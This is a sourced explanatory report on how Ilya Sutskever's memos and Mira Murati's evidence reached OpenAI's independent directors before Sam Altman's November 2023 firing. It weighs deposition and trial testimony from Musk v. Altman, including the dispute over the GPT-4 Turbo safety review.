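# How staff concerns reached OpenAI's directors before the November 2023 firing

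## OpenAI's board in 2023 and the five days of the firing

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Tuesday night, the company had agreed to take him back. Two of OpenAI's most senior people had helped bring about the firing. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had sent memos to the three directors who did not work at the company, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had given them evidence of her own. How the directors could act on this material depended on OpenAI's unusual legal structure.

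### A nonprofit board in charge of a business

The founders set OpenAI up in 2015 as a nonprofit to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. By 2019, according to the BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos*, they had realised that computing power would cost far more than they had planned, and OpenAI created a for-profit arm that could take investors' money. Investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in.

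The nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., controlled the for-profit business through a wholly owned company called OpenAI GP LLC (Fan and Nguyen, 2025, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*). A majority of the nonprofit's directors could therefore dismiss the chief executive of the whole enterprise. Their duty was to the mission of building safe artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do any task a person can) for everyone's benefit, and investors' profits came second. Microsoft, by far the largest investor, had no seat on the board.

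In an ordinary company, shareholders can vote out directors they dislike. OpenAI's directors chose one another. Under bylaws from January 2016, a majority of the board could add or remove members, and The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* described the board as "answerable only to itself". The majority could also act by written consent, without a formal meeting or any warning to the director it was removing. (OpenAI has since changed the structure. In October 2025 it turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and the nonprofit took a stake of about 26 percent.)

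Directors with this much power still had to find out what was happening inside the company. Foley & Lardner (2024), a law firm that drew lessons for boards from the affair, explains that Delaware law gives directors a duty of care, which requires them to be reasonably informed of the material facts when they make a decision, and that courts hold directors of nonprofits to the same standards as directors of businesses. But directors who don't work at a company rarely see its products being tested or sit in the meetings where managers decide to release them. They rely on what the chief executive sends them, the answers they get at board meetings, and whatever staff choose to tell them. If the chief executive leaves something out and nobody else mentions it, the directors may not know to ask about it.

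### The six directors

OpenAI's board had six members at the start of November 2023, three of whom worked at the company. The board was unusually small for a company with a reported value of $80 billion.

| Director | Position in November 2023 | Worked at OpenAI? | On the new board announced on 21 November? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive | Yes | No |
| Greg Brockman | President of OpenAI and chair of the board | Yes | No |
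| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist | Yes | No |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer site | No | Yes |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | No | No |
| Helen Toner | Researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology | No | No |

D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner were the independent directors, meaning that OpenAI did not employ them. They also held no equity in it, but Fan and Nguyen doubt that they were independent in a wider sense. D'Angelo's company was building Poe, a chatbot platform that arguably competed with OpenAI, though D'Angelo has described the two as closer to collaborators. McCauley and Toner had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and takes long-term risks from AI seriously. These connections are a reason to read the directors' accounts with some care, but they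 don't establish why any of the three voted as they did.

Three directors who were not OpenAI employees had left the board, and their seats were still empty in November. Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist, left early in 2023, and Fan and Nguyen connect the departure to possible conflicts with Hoffman's other investments. Shivon Zilis, also an investor, and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman, left as well. With six directors remaining, a majority took four votes instead of the five it would have taken on a board of nine.

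The departures halved the number of independent directors to three, who then needed only one insider's vote to dismiss Altman. Sutskever supplied it. On paper, the departures should have made Altman safer, since all the insiders remained on the board. Sutskever had also written the memos, so he cast a deciding vote on his own evidence, which is relevant to judging how the board handled it.

The public record shows no formal way for other employees to report concerns to the independent directors before the firing, such as a hotline to the board or a director or committee assigned to hear staff complaints. OpenAI may have had internal policies that it never published. The ordinary route was through management, up to Altman and Brockman. Brockman also chaired the board, so an employee who wrote to the chair would have been writing to Altman's second-in-command. OpenAI and Microsoft ran a joint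 Deployment Safety Board that reviewed models before release, but it was separate from the board of directors.

In the autumn of 2023, the independent directors heard concerns through informal contact. Toner later testified that one starting point for the decision to fire Altman was Sutskever getting in touch to confide some concerns (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Sutskever was a fellow director and needed no special channel, but Murati was not a director.

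### From 17 to 21 November

The dates below follow Fan and Nguyen's reconstruction, which they drew largely from press reports of the time.

- Friday 17 November. The board told Altman of the dismissal on a video call at about noon in California, then announced it on OpenAI's website. Brockman was not at the meeting. The board removed Brockman as chair but wanted to keep him as president, and he resigned within hours. Murati became interim chief executive. By Brockman's account, Murati was the only member of the management team who had known beforehand. Microsoft found out about a minute before the public did.
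- Saturday 18 November. Unnamed sources told reporters that the board, under pressure from investors and employees, now wanted Altman and Brockman back.
- Sunday 19 November. The board instead named Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming service Twitch, as interim chief executive. Murati went back to being chief technology officer.
- Monday 20 November. Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI laboratory. Most of OpenAI's staff signed a letter threatening to follow them, and Sutskever, who signed too, publicly regretted having taken part in the firing.
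- Tuesday 21 November. At about ten at night in California, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman's return. Accounts that put the return on 22 November mean the same agreement.

Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, chaired the new three-member board. The other members were Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner lost their seats. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but did not at first rejoin the board. Altman also agreed to an investigation, which the law firm WilmerHale carried out.

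Newsday (2023) traced the firing to the nonprofit's control of the business, which let four directors remove the head of a company in which investors had put billions. Their decision lasted less than a week. Fan and Nguyen attribute this to weak enforcement, since the directors had formal authority over Altman but no way to uphold their decision once investors and employees refused to accept it. That explanation seems right but incomplete, because the directors had also told investors and employees very little about why they had acted.

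### The public reason

In a statement published on the day of the firing (OpenAI, 2023), the board said that after a "deliberative review process" it had concluded that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It said that this had hindered its work and that it had lost confidence in his leadership. The board gave no examples and did not mention that anyone inside the company had come forward. It also said that a majority of its members were independent. This was true of the four directors who remained after the firing, three of whom were outsiders, but not of the six-member board before it.

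The board complained that Altman had not been candid with it. It did not accuse him of theft or of releasing a dangerous product. The complaint was still serious, because a board of part-time outsiders relied on him to know what the company was doing, but it is very hard for anyone else to check without the details.

Other explanations circulated after the firing. Fortune (2023) quoted an early account that blamed it on a "breakdown in communications" between Altman and the board and ruled out security or privacy practices as the cause. It also reported a popular theory that the directors thought Altman was commercialising the technology too fast, and noted that outsiders had too little information to judge the decision. More than two years later, Toner testified that there had been "no one single cause". Toner said the directors had seen a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty,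 candour and resistance to the board's oversight. This fits the 2023 statement much better than it fits the commercialisation theory, although a director might well have had both concerns.

### Musk v. Altman

Toner gave that testimony in a lawsuit Elon Musk brought over OpenAI's nonprofit mission. Musk co-founded OpenAI, gave it about $38 million in its early years, and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI, alleging that they had breached a charitable trust by abandoning the mission and had unjustly enriched themselves. He also sued Microsoft, alleging that it had helped them. The defendants denied the claims, and OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk, who by then owned a rival AI company, wanted to hurt a competitor. Witnesses gave depositions during 2025, and the trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026.

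The trial ended on 18 May. The nine-person advisory jury deliberated for less than two hours and found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict that day and dismissed the claims. Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

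The verdict decided only whether Musk had sued in time. According to The Decoder (2026), the verdict form shows that the jurors answered questions about the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for bringing a claim, and did not reach the allegations themselves. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that the finding implied Musk had noticed the conduct in question more than three years before filing. The jurors did not determine whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* pointed out that they also did not need to consider OpenAI's defence that Musk had acted improperly by trying to hire away its staff, or the separate question about Microsoft.

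Musk's case never included a claim about whether the board was right to fire Altman. Musk did ask the court to remove Altman from office, but as a remedy for the alleged breach of trust. His lawyers also cited the firing throughout the trial to argue that even OpenAI's own board had not trusted Altman, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. The judge said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding that Musk had waited too long to sue. That finding can't have been about the firing, which took place within the three years before he sued. Neither side can fairly cite the outcome as a judgment on what the directors did in 2023.

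### How far to trust the evidence

The lawsuit's testimony is its lasting contribution to this subject. Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging* reported 11 days of live testimony, more than 20 witnesses and hundreds of exhibits. Witnesses at trial and in depositions (recorded, sworn questioning before trial that can be used in court) risk prosecution if they lie, and opposing lawyers can confront them with documents. That makes sworn testimony the best evidence available on who sent what to whom. But the witnesses were recalling events from at least two years earlier, and they were answering questions chosen by lawyers in a fight over money and control. When a witness swears that a colleague described an incident, the testimony is good evidence of the conversation but much weaker evidence of the incident.

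Sutskever confirmed in court that he wrote a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". His testimony settles that the memo existed and what he alleged in it. A day later, Altman rejected under oath the testimony that had depicted him as dishonest. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) quoted the judge as saying that the trial came down to whom the jurors would believe. The jurors decided the case on timing, so they didn't have to say whom they believed.

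Directors have also spoken publicly outside court. They know firsthand what they received, what they asked and why they voted as they did. But nobody cross-examined them on these statements, and those who lost their seats have an interest in showing that their votes were justified. Their statements are most credible where they match testimony or a document from the time.

Reporters can reach people who would never speak on the record, and they sometimes see the documents themselves. But readers usually can't tell how close an unnamed source was to the events or what that source wanted, so the early coverage calls for caution. Within days, one source told reporters that the dispute was a clash of cultures, with Altman and Brockman favoring commerce and Sutskever favoring the mission. That version spread well before any director had explained the decision under oath. Where reporters have read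 a memo, their account is good evidence of its contents, but it doesn't establish that the contents are true.

The public knows the WilmerHale review mainly through a summary that OpenAI issued. The lawyers had access to people and documents that no journalist had, but the summary came from the company whose chief executive was under review, and outsiders cannot check it against the interviews. The summary is therefore weaker evidence of what the lawyers heard than of what OpenAI announced.

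## Sutskever's sworn account of the memos to independent directors

Ilya Sutskever gave his deposition in San Francisco on 1 October 2025, nearly two years after the firing. Steven Molo, for Musk, and Sarah Eddy, for OpenAI, both asked how he had taken his concerns to the independent directors. Only excerpts of the transcript are public. The version posted online as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* contains 27 of at least 353 pages, so the lawyers sometimes refer to earlier answers that are not in it. Sutskever testified again at the trial on 11 May 2026, and Toner has described the same events twice, on a podcast and under oath. Together, these accounts show most of how the concerns reached the directors, but they don't date every step.

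### Waiting for a majority

Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year before he acted. When Eddy asked how long he had been planning to propose it, Sutskever said "planning" was the wrong word, because removal had not been feasible. He testified that he was waiting until "the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam".

That happened after several directors left in quick succession. Sutskever could not remember which ones, but he presumably meant Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd. With them gone, he and the three independent directors could form a majority.

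For about a year, Sutskever, one of OpenAI's most senior people, thought that Altman should perhaps go as chief executive, and he apparently did not tell the directors whose job was to supervise Altman. He had some reason to wait, because a director friendly to Altman could have passed the complaint on to him before anyone looked into it. But with an earlier warning, the directors could have had time to try something short of dismissal, such as asking for documents or hiring a law firm to investigate.

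Press accounts differ on whether Sutskever spent about a year gathering evidence or thinking about his concerns. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported from the trial that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board. According to the headline of Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown*, he spent a year building the 52-page document. Reuters also reported that he confirmed thinking about action for at least a year, and Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* described a year of thinking about his concerns.

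Sutskever's deposition is much more consistent with a year of thinking than with a year of compiling the document. He testified that he prepared it because independent directors asked for it, after they had already talked with him. Toner places such conversations mostly in October 2023. Sutskever may have kept some earlier material, but if he assembled the document in a few weeks, he had far less time to check it than the headlines imply.

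### The first conversation with Toner

Toner testified that Sutskever made the first move, and Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) reported that she described his concerns about Altman as serious.

She had given a fuller version in May 2024, on The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024), describing a series of conversations with two unnamed executives. They suddenly began telling the directors about experiences with Altman that they had not felt comfortable sharing before. They said they could not trust him and he was creating a toxic atmosphere, and used the phrase "psychological abuse". They did not think he was the right person to lead the company to artificial general intelligence, and they saw no point in giving him feedback because they did not believe he would change.

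The two executives were almost certainly Sutskever and Murati, since both gave the directors evidence that autumn. But Toner described them together, so her account doesn't show which of them said what. She also said the directors had their own complaints about Altman going back years. So Sutskever's approach may have started the discussion of firing Altman without being the first reason for it.

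Sutskever's account of the first conversation is much less detailed. In the published excerpts, Eddy mentions a conversation with Toner "concerning Sam's management problems" that Sutskever had already described, but the excerpts don't include his description. Sutskever said he had not interacted very often with Toner or McCauley in 2023 before that conversation. In both accounts, the conversation took place and was about how Altman ran the company.

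Toner was an unlikely confidante for Sutskever. In October 2023 she published a paper that he remembered as praising Anthropic, a rival AI company. He testified that he thought this "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. He discussed with Altman whether Toner should leave the board and expressed support for the idea at least once.

The excerpts don't establish whether this came before or after he confided in her. Toner said on the podcast that Altman tried to push her off the board in late October, when the directors were already talking seriously about firing him. If Sutskever's support dates from then, he and Altman were discussing her removal in the same weeks that he was talking to her about removing Altman.

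Futurism's *Trial by Fire*, drawing on a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, reported that the directors told Sutskever they had worried he was a spy testing their loyalty. Hagey's sources for this are anonymous, but the worry is easy to believe, and it would help explain why the directors wanted more than his word.

### The request for screenshots

Before Sutskever wrote to the three independent directors, he had told them that he thought Altman lied and set executives against one another, and they had expressed concern. He was then asked for evidence. Sutskever thought the request had "most likely" come from D'Angelo, but said it might have come from all three directors together. He did not remember when it came. As he best recalled, D'Angelo asked whether he had screenshots.

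Sutskever was clear that the independent directors had asked for the document, but vague about which of them had. They had heard a serious accusation, and asking for support was a sensible first step, but the problem was that they asked the accuser to choose the evidence. Sutskever said that he was "pretty careful" in preparing the document and wanted to build up a picture from many small pieces. Most, perhaps all, of the screenshots came from Murati.

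### The two memos

The Altman memo ran to 52 pages and became Exhibit 19 at the deposition. On its first page, Sutskever wrote that "Sam exhibits a consistent pattern of lying" and that Altman undermined his executives and pitted them against one another. The memo described episodes under headings such as "Pitting People Against Each Other" and "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback". It included text messages between Altman and Brockman and a copy of Murati's review of Altman, both of which Sutskever got from Murati. One part dealt with the safety review of GPT-4 Turbo.

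Molo asked what Sutskever had wanted the directors to do. Sutskever replied that he wanted them to be aware of the contents, but that he thought the appropriate action was "termination".

Most of the episodes the lawyers raised concern management, and few involve product safety. Sutskever saw a connection between the two, and Republic World quoted his view that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to safe AGI". His argument is reasonable, since a board with a duty to the mission has to care whether executives can believe what the chief executive tells them. But it doesn't make each episode serious enough to justify dismissal, and Altman disputes the overall picture. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, he told the court that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board".

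Sutskever also wrote a memo criticising Brockman and sent it to the directors. Much less is public about this memo than about the one on Altman. Sutskever testified that various lawyers, including his own, had copies. Molo complained that Musk's side had never received one, and Sutskever's lawyer, Simona Agnolucci, answered that it had never asked. Under the lawyers' agreement, they could keep copies of the Altman memo for three days after the deposition and then had to return them.

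Outsiders therefore know the memos mainly through the lawyers' questions and through journalists who have read them. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz read them for a New Yorker article about Altman, which is discussed in a podcast episode, Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026), *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*. The article describes about seventy pages of Slack messages and personnel documents with explanatory text, as well as photographs taken with a phone, apparently to avoid detection on company devices.

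The Altman memo is 52 pages long, 18 fewer than the seventy pages the article describes. The extra pages may be the Brockman memo, since the article covers both documents, but this is a guess because no public source gives that memo's length.

### Delivery by disappearing email

Sutskever sent the Altman memo to D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner as a disappearing email. Futurism identified the tool as Gmail's self-destructing email function. Sutskever said he had worried the memos would leak. When Molo pressed him on what he feared would happen if they did, he called it "a generalized concern".

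Sutskever testified that if Altman had found out about the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever said he did not send the memo to the entire board because he was holding the discussions only with the independent directors. The full board also included Altman and Brockman, the two men he was accusing.

Leaving them out at that stage was a sensible precaution. Investigators often collect evidence before telling the subject of a complaint, who might otherwise pressure witnesses or destroy records. But they would normally put the allegations to the subject before anyone decided what to do. The directors very probably did not do this with Altman, since Toner said they told almost no one in advance except their legal team.

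Sending the memo by disappearing email is harder to defend. It lowered the risk of a leak but made the memo harder to use as evidence. Directors checking 52 pages of allegations need to reread them, compare them with other documents and show them to a lawyer, and they may later need to show what they relied on. At least one copy survived, because the lawyers had it to mark as an exhibit. The public testimony doesn't establish whether any of the three directors kept a copy while they were deciding.

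### Why other employees could not do the same

Nearly every step depended on Sutskever being both an employee and a director. As chief scientist, he worked with Altman and Murati and knew about disputes that an outside director would never have seen. As a director, he could call Toner without explaining why an employee wanted to speak to the board. He knew which directors were friendly with Altman and could tell when the balance of the board had changed. He also had a vote, which the independent directors needed to act on what he told them.

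An engineer with the same concerns would have had none of these advantages, except perhaps some of the knowledge. The independent directors were rarely at OpenAI's offices. Sutskever testified that he saw McCauley there about as often as there were board meetings, and that Toner, who he believed lived in Washington at least part of the time, did not attend every meeting in person. Toner said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner* (2025) that board members are generally poorly placed to describe a company's culture because they are not immersed in it as employees are. An engineer would also have had to guess which directors would keep a complaint from Altman. Even Sutskever, who sat on the board with them, waited a year before he felt able to act.

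Staff did not strictly need a board seat to reach the directors, since Murati did so without one. But she was the chief technology officer, and Sutskever passed much of her material to them.

A widely repeated early news report said instead that staff had written to the board about a research breakthrough known as Q*. On The Cognitive Revolution, Toner called the story "totally false". She said the directors knew about the research but never received a letter about a breakthrough, and did not base their decision on a letter from employees. She said she had long kept quiet about this because, as a former director, she still owed OpenAI confidentiality.

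Sutskever's two positions also gave him too many roles in the process. He made the complaint, assembled the evidence, and then voted on the result. In an ordinary workplace investigation, different people would do these jobs so that someone without a stake in the complaint tested the evidence. At OpenAI, the three independent directors had to test it, and they knew much less about the company than he did.

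### Tracing five of the claims

Eddy went through parts of the Altman memo and asked Sutskever where he had got his information. The table lists his answers on five claims. "Firsthand" means Sutskever saw or heard the event himself.

| Claim in the Altman memo | Sutskever's source | Firsthand or secondhand? | Did Sutskever check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman used to run, pushed him out for similar behaviour | Murati, who was relaying a conversation with Brad Lightcap, an OpenAI executive | Secondhand, through at least two people | No. He did not ask Lightcap |
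| The payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman | Murati | Secondhand | No. He did not ask Brockman |
| Altman pitted Daniela Amodei, a former OpenAI executive, against Murati | Murati | Secondhand for Sutskever, though Murati was involved | No check in his testimony |
| Altman told Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki, a senior researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run | His own dealings with Altman, at least in part | Firsthand for what Altman told Sutskever. Unclear for what Altman told Pachocki | Unclear |
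| Altman took no firm position when Dario Amodei, Daniela's brother, wanted to run all research and have Brockman fired | Not stated, although the memo listed Sutskever as a party to the dispute | Unclear | Unclear |

The Y Combinator claim is the weakest of the five as evidence. Lightcap told Murati, Murati told Sutskever, and Sutskever told the directors. The published testimony doesn't cover how Lightcap knew. Each person in such a chain can leave out a qualification or report a guess as fact, and the final reader can't tell.

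Whether Y Combinator fired Altman is also disputed. Altman has denied it, and Paul Graham, Y Combinator's co-founder, has said publicly that he wanted Altman to choose between Y Combinator and OpenAI. Farrow and Marantz, who interviewed several Y Combinator founders and partners, concluded that the parting was not entirely mutual. A call to Graham might not have settled the matter, but the directors would have heard a different account.

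Sutskever said that checking the Stripe claim with Brockman "didn't occur to me", and that he fully believed what Murati told him. Asking Brockman would have been awkward, since he was the subject of the other memo and close to Altman, but Sutskever did not give that as his reason. In the memo he had introduced the claim as his "understanding", which gave the reader fair warning. The claim was also an odd one to include, because how Brockman left an earlier job has very little to do with whether Altman was honest with the board.

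The claim about Daniela Amodei and Murati is different because Murati was one of the two people involved. She could tell the directors what Altman had said to her and answer their questions. They would still have lacked Amodei's version, and talking to her would have been risky for them because by 2023 she was at Anthropic, a competitor.

Sutskever could speak most reliably about the episode involving Pachocki, because he knew what Altman had told him and could have compared it with what Pachocki had heard. In *OpenAI #12*, thezvi summarised Hagey's reporting that Altman had promised each man he could direct the company's research, which led to months of lost productivity, and that Sutskever then began looking to replace Altman. If that is right, a member of the board had witnessed the incident himself, but the directors still had to decide what it showed. Altman might have been lying, avoiding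 a quarrel or changing his mind. Eddy asked Sutskever whether he had perceived it as lying, but his lawyer objected and he did not answer.

The claim about Dario Amodei has a different problem. Sutskever testified that he didn't know exactly what Amodei's conditions were, but that he thought they were unfair and Altman should have rejected them outright. He faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting them, which is a complaint about indecision and doesn't support the charge of lying.

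Three of the five claims reached Sutskever through Murati, so they are not three independent pieces of evidence. If she misunderstood or disliked Altman, that could have distorted much of the memo. She may still have reported everything accurately, and she supplied screenshots for parts of the memo.

### The interviews that Sutskever did not hold

At several points in the memo, Sutskever suggested that the directors talk to particular colleagues, including Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. He named another colleague, Peter Welinder, as a witness, and recorded that Diane Yoon had been present at meetings between Murati and Altman.

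Sutskever himself did not speak to Yoon, Lightcap, or Jason Kwon, the lawyer whose opinion was at issue in the GPT-4 Turbo episode. When Eddy asked why he had not approached the people he named, he again said it had not occurred to him. As far as he knew, no director had spoken to Welinder. He did not know whether anyone had followed up his suggestions about McGrew and Ryder, and he recalled no discussion with the other directors about interviewing any of these people.

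His answers leave open whether D'Angelo, McCauley or Toner made inquiries without telling him, but Toner's statement that the directors told almost no one makes many interviews unlikely. Sutskever voted without asking whether anyone had talked to the witnesses he had proposed. He was a director, with the same duty as the others to inform himself before voting, so he could not fairly leave the investigation to them as an employee bringing a complaint could.

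In 2025, Eddy asked Sutskever whether relying on secondhand knowledge had been a mistake. Sutskever said that such knowledge can be very useful but is "an invitation for further investigation". He said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

This was a criticism of his method, but Sutskever did not withdraw the accusations. When Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view about GPT-4 Turbo, he said no. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* reports that at the trial seven months later, he stood by his part in the firing.

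### Why the directors moved quickly and in secret

Asked to assess the process that led to the firing, Sutskever told Eddy that it "was rushed". He put this down to the board's inexperience "in board matters". (The later review by WilmerHale criticised the process as well.)

Toner remembers the process as more deliberate. On The TED AI Show, she said the directors talked everything over "very intensively" for several weeks before concluding that OpenAI needed a different chief executive. The two descriptions are compatible, because the four directors could have spent weeks discussing the firing while doing very little to test the evidence.

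Once they had decided, the directors thought they could not let Altman find out. Toner said that if he had "any inkling", he would "do everything in his power to undermine the board" and stop it from being able to fire him (Lawler, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member explains why they fired Sam Altman*). Sutskever feared this too. Toner said that staff were also afraid, because they had seen Altman retaliate against critics. If she was right, every interview would have put the interviewee at some risk, and every extra person who knew would have made a leak more likely.

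Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, published parts of Toner's deposition. In them, she described an April 2023 email in which Altman told the board that D'Angelo had a conflict of interest and seemed to need to step down. Toner thought that Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove a director who had become more active. She said that Altman tried to remove her in October.

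Such moves mattered because the board was closely divided. If Toner had been removed and a supporter of Altman had taken her seat, the board would have split three to three and could no longer have dismissed him. Removing her without replacing her would not have saved him, because Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley would still have held three of the five votes. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever needed only one more vote to remove her, and Sutskever had already told Altman at least once that he supported her departure.

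The directors had good reason to keep the matter from Altman and not to wait for months, but that reason justifies much less of what they left undone. They could have questioned Murati closely about the claims that depended on her, without telling anyone new. They had access to lawyers, who could have sorted the memo into what Sutskever had witnessed, what documents supported and what he had only been told, then spoken in confidence to one or two of the people he named. The directors could also have based their decision only on incidents they had witnessed or could document, and set aside the stories about Y Combinator and Stripe. They may have done some of this, since Toner says they had their own reasons for distrusting Altman. But Sutskever, who voted with them, recalled no discussion of any interviews.

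Both witnesses have interests that may bias their accounts. Toner lost her seat over the decision, and Sutskever still owned a large stake in OpenAI when he testified, which WIRED put at about $7 billion. He also told Molo that OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. His remark about a rushed process suited the company, but his accusations against its chief executive and his refusal to retract them did not, which makes that part of his testimony more persuasive. He also admitted failings of his own, which he had little to gain by inventing.

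The four directors voted on a video call on 16 November, according to Futurism, and told Altman the next day. They had protected the decision by keeping it secret, but this also prevented them from learning how the staff would react. Eddy read Sutskever a passage from a Wall Street Journal article by Hagey, which reported that he had expected employees to cheer. Sutskever said he had not expected cheering, but had "not expected them to feel strongly either way". Within three days, most employees were threatening to leave.

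By then the directors badly needed to explain themselves, but much of their evidence had come from someone who still worked at the company. thezvi, again summarising Hagey, wrote that they stayed largely silent to protect Murati. They did not explain the firing even to her when they asked her to become interim chief executive.

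## Murati's evidence to the directors and in court

Mira Murati complained to Altman in a document dated 30 September 2022, more than a year before the directors fired him. The document became public through *Musk v. Altman*. Field (2026) reports in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that she had apparently given it to him directly.

### The complaints of September 2022

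Murati wrote that "constant panic" over projects, people and goals was producing "chaos and churn". OpenAI's leaders talked about focus, she said, but they tried to do everything at once because the pressure to change priorities never stopped. She also said Altman was hard to work for because he would tell her that a person or a project was failing and, in the same conversation, that he didn't really know what was going on and might be wrong.

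Murati proposed modest remedies. She wanted Altman to "get informed" and to propose changes through official channels. She also wanted him to come to her first when he was worried about her area, writing, "I don't want to find out from others."

She also objected to how the company pursued revenue. Its most-cited goal was to bring in $100 million, and she wrote that Altman did not mind how the company reached it. In a filing that Heath quotes, Musk's lawyers later attributed the urgency to Microsoft, which they said had told Altman that OpenAI needed $100 million in revenue to secure the next $10 billion of investment.

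Murati can't have written this document to justify the firing, because nobody was yet discussing one with the directors. The published passages read like a senior manager asking her boss to work differently. They don't accuse Altman of lying about safety or suggest that he should leave.

### The head of human resources at their meetings

Murati's relations with Altman later got worse, according to thezvi's summary of Hagey's reporting. One of Murati's complaints was that Brockman, who reported to her, went over her head to Altman whenever they disagreed. Altman responded to her feedback by bringing the head of human resources to their one-on-one meetings until she said she would not share the feedback with the board. In Futurism's version, also based on Hagey, this went on for weeks and ended when she promised to keep certain information from the directors.

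This seems to be the episode that Sutskever described under the heading "Subtle Retaliation" in his memo about Altman. Diane Yoon, who he said attended meetings between the two, was presumably the human resources chief in Hagey's account.

"Retaliation" is Sutskever's interpretation. Companies often bring in human resources when an employee has complained about a manager, partly to protect the employee. But the way the practice reportedly ended makes that innocent explanation harder to accept. If Altman stopped bringing a third person once Murati agreed not to go to the board, he seems to have cared mainly about where her feedback would go. This account appears to come from Murati's side, however, and Sutskever never asked Yoon, who had been in the room and could have confirmed or corrected it.

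Altman does not seem to have answered this allegation specifically. He told the court there had been misunderstandings, and he has told reporters that he used to be "too much of a conflict avoider", but neither remark explains the meetings.

This is one of the most worrying episodes in the case for anyone designing a reporting route. Murati, one of the most senior people at OpenAI, took her complaint directly to Altman, as most workplace policies ask employees to do. According to Hagey, she ended up assuring him that she would not tell the board, which supervised him.

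### How the directors came to ask her

In his first call to Toner, Sutskever suggested that she talk to Murati rather than setting out his own complaints, Futurism reports. In a later call, Murati told Toner about Altman's management, including the meetings with human resources.

Murati told reporters in April 2026 that "the board sought feedback, and I shared what I was seeing." Others describe her as more active. In thezvi's summary, she "came to the board" with her complaints, and Field writes that by some accounts she more or less started the internal discussion about Altman.

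The difference affects what the directors could reasonably expect of her. An employee who goes to the board has usually thought about what she wants it to do. If directors call an employee to ask about her boss, she can hardly refuse to answer, and she may answer honestly without wanting anyone dismissed. On the available evidence, Murati was probably closer to the second case, although she also gave Sutskever a lot of material, which took more effort than answering a question.

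Murati's evidence reached the directors through her own conversations with them and through the screenshots she gave Sutskever, which he used in his memo. Sutskever testified that he had probably shown her the finished memo, though he had no definite memory of doing so, and that he had shown it to nobody else at OpenAI before sending it. Nobody has established whether she saw it. If she did, she knew he was using her screenshots to call Altman a liar and had a chance to object. If she didn't, the directors were reading her evidence alongside conclusions she had never seen.

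### GPT-4 Turbo

The best-documented episode in the memo took place in 2023, when OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-4 Turbo. Altman told Murati that the legal department had decided the model did not need review by the Deployment Safety Board, OpenAI's joint panel with Microsoft.

Murati checked over Slack with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as general counsel in 2021. According to reporters who read the memo, he replied, "ugh . . . confused where sam got that impression".

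Peters (2026) reported on Murati's deposition from the trial in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*. Asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, as she understood it, Murati said "No". She also described a "misalignment" between Altman and another man, and said she had confirmed that they were not saying the same thing. To be safe, she made sure the model went through the review.

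This is stronger evidence than the stories about Y Combinator and Stripe. Murati had heard Altman's statement herself, and Kwon knew what legal advice he had given. Kwon wrote his reply at the time, before the firing, and he had no obvious reason to harm Altman; he is still an executive at OpenAI. In the part of her deposition that Heath published, McCauley agreed that the misstatement about the lawyers was one of the incidents behind the firing, and added that the directors "saw screenshots to that effect".

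The exchange shows that Altman's account of the legal advice did not match Kwon's, but it doesn't show whether Altman knew his account was wrong. Kwon wrote of an "impression", and Altman might have misunderstood a conversation or heard something from another lawyer. Sutskever therefore claimed more than Kwon's reply can prove when he headed this part of the memo "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". Kwon could have told the directors what he had said to Altman.

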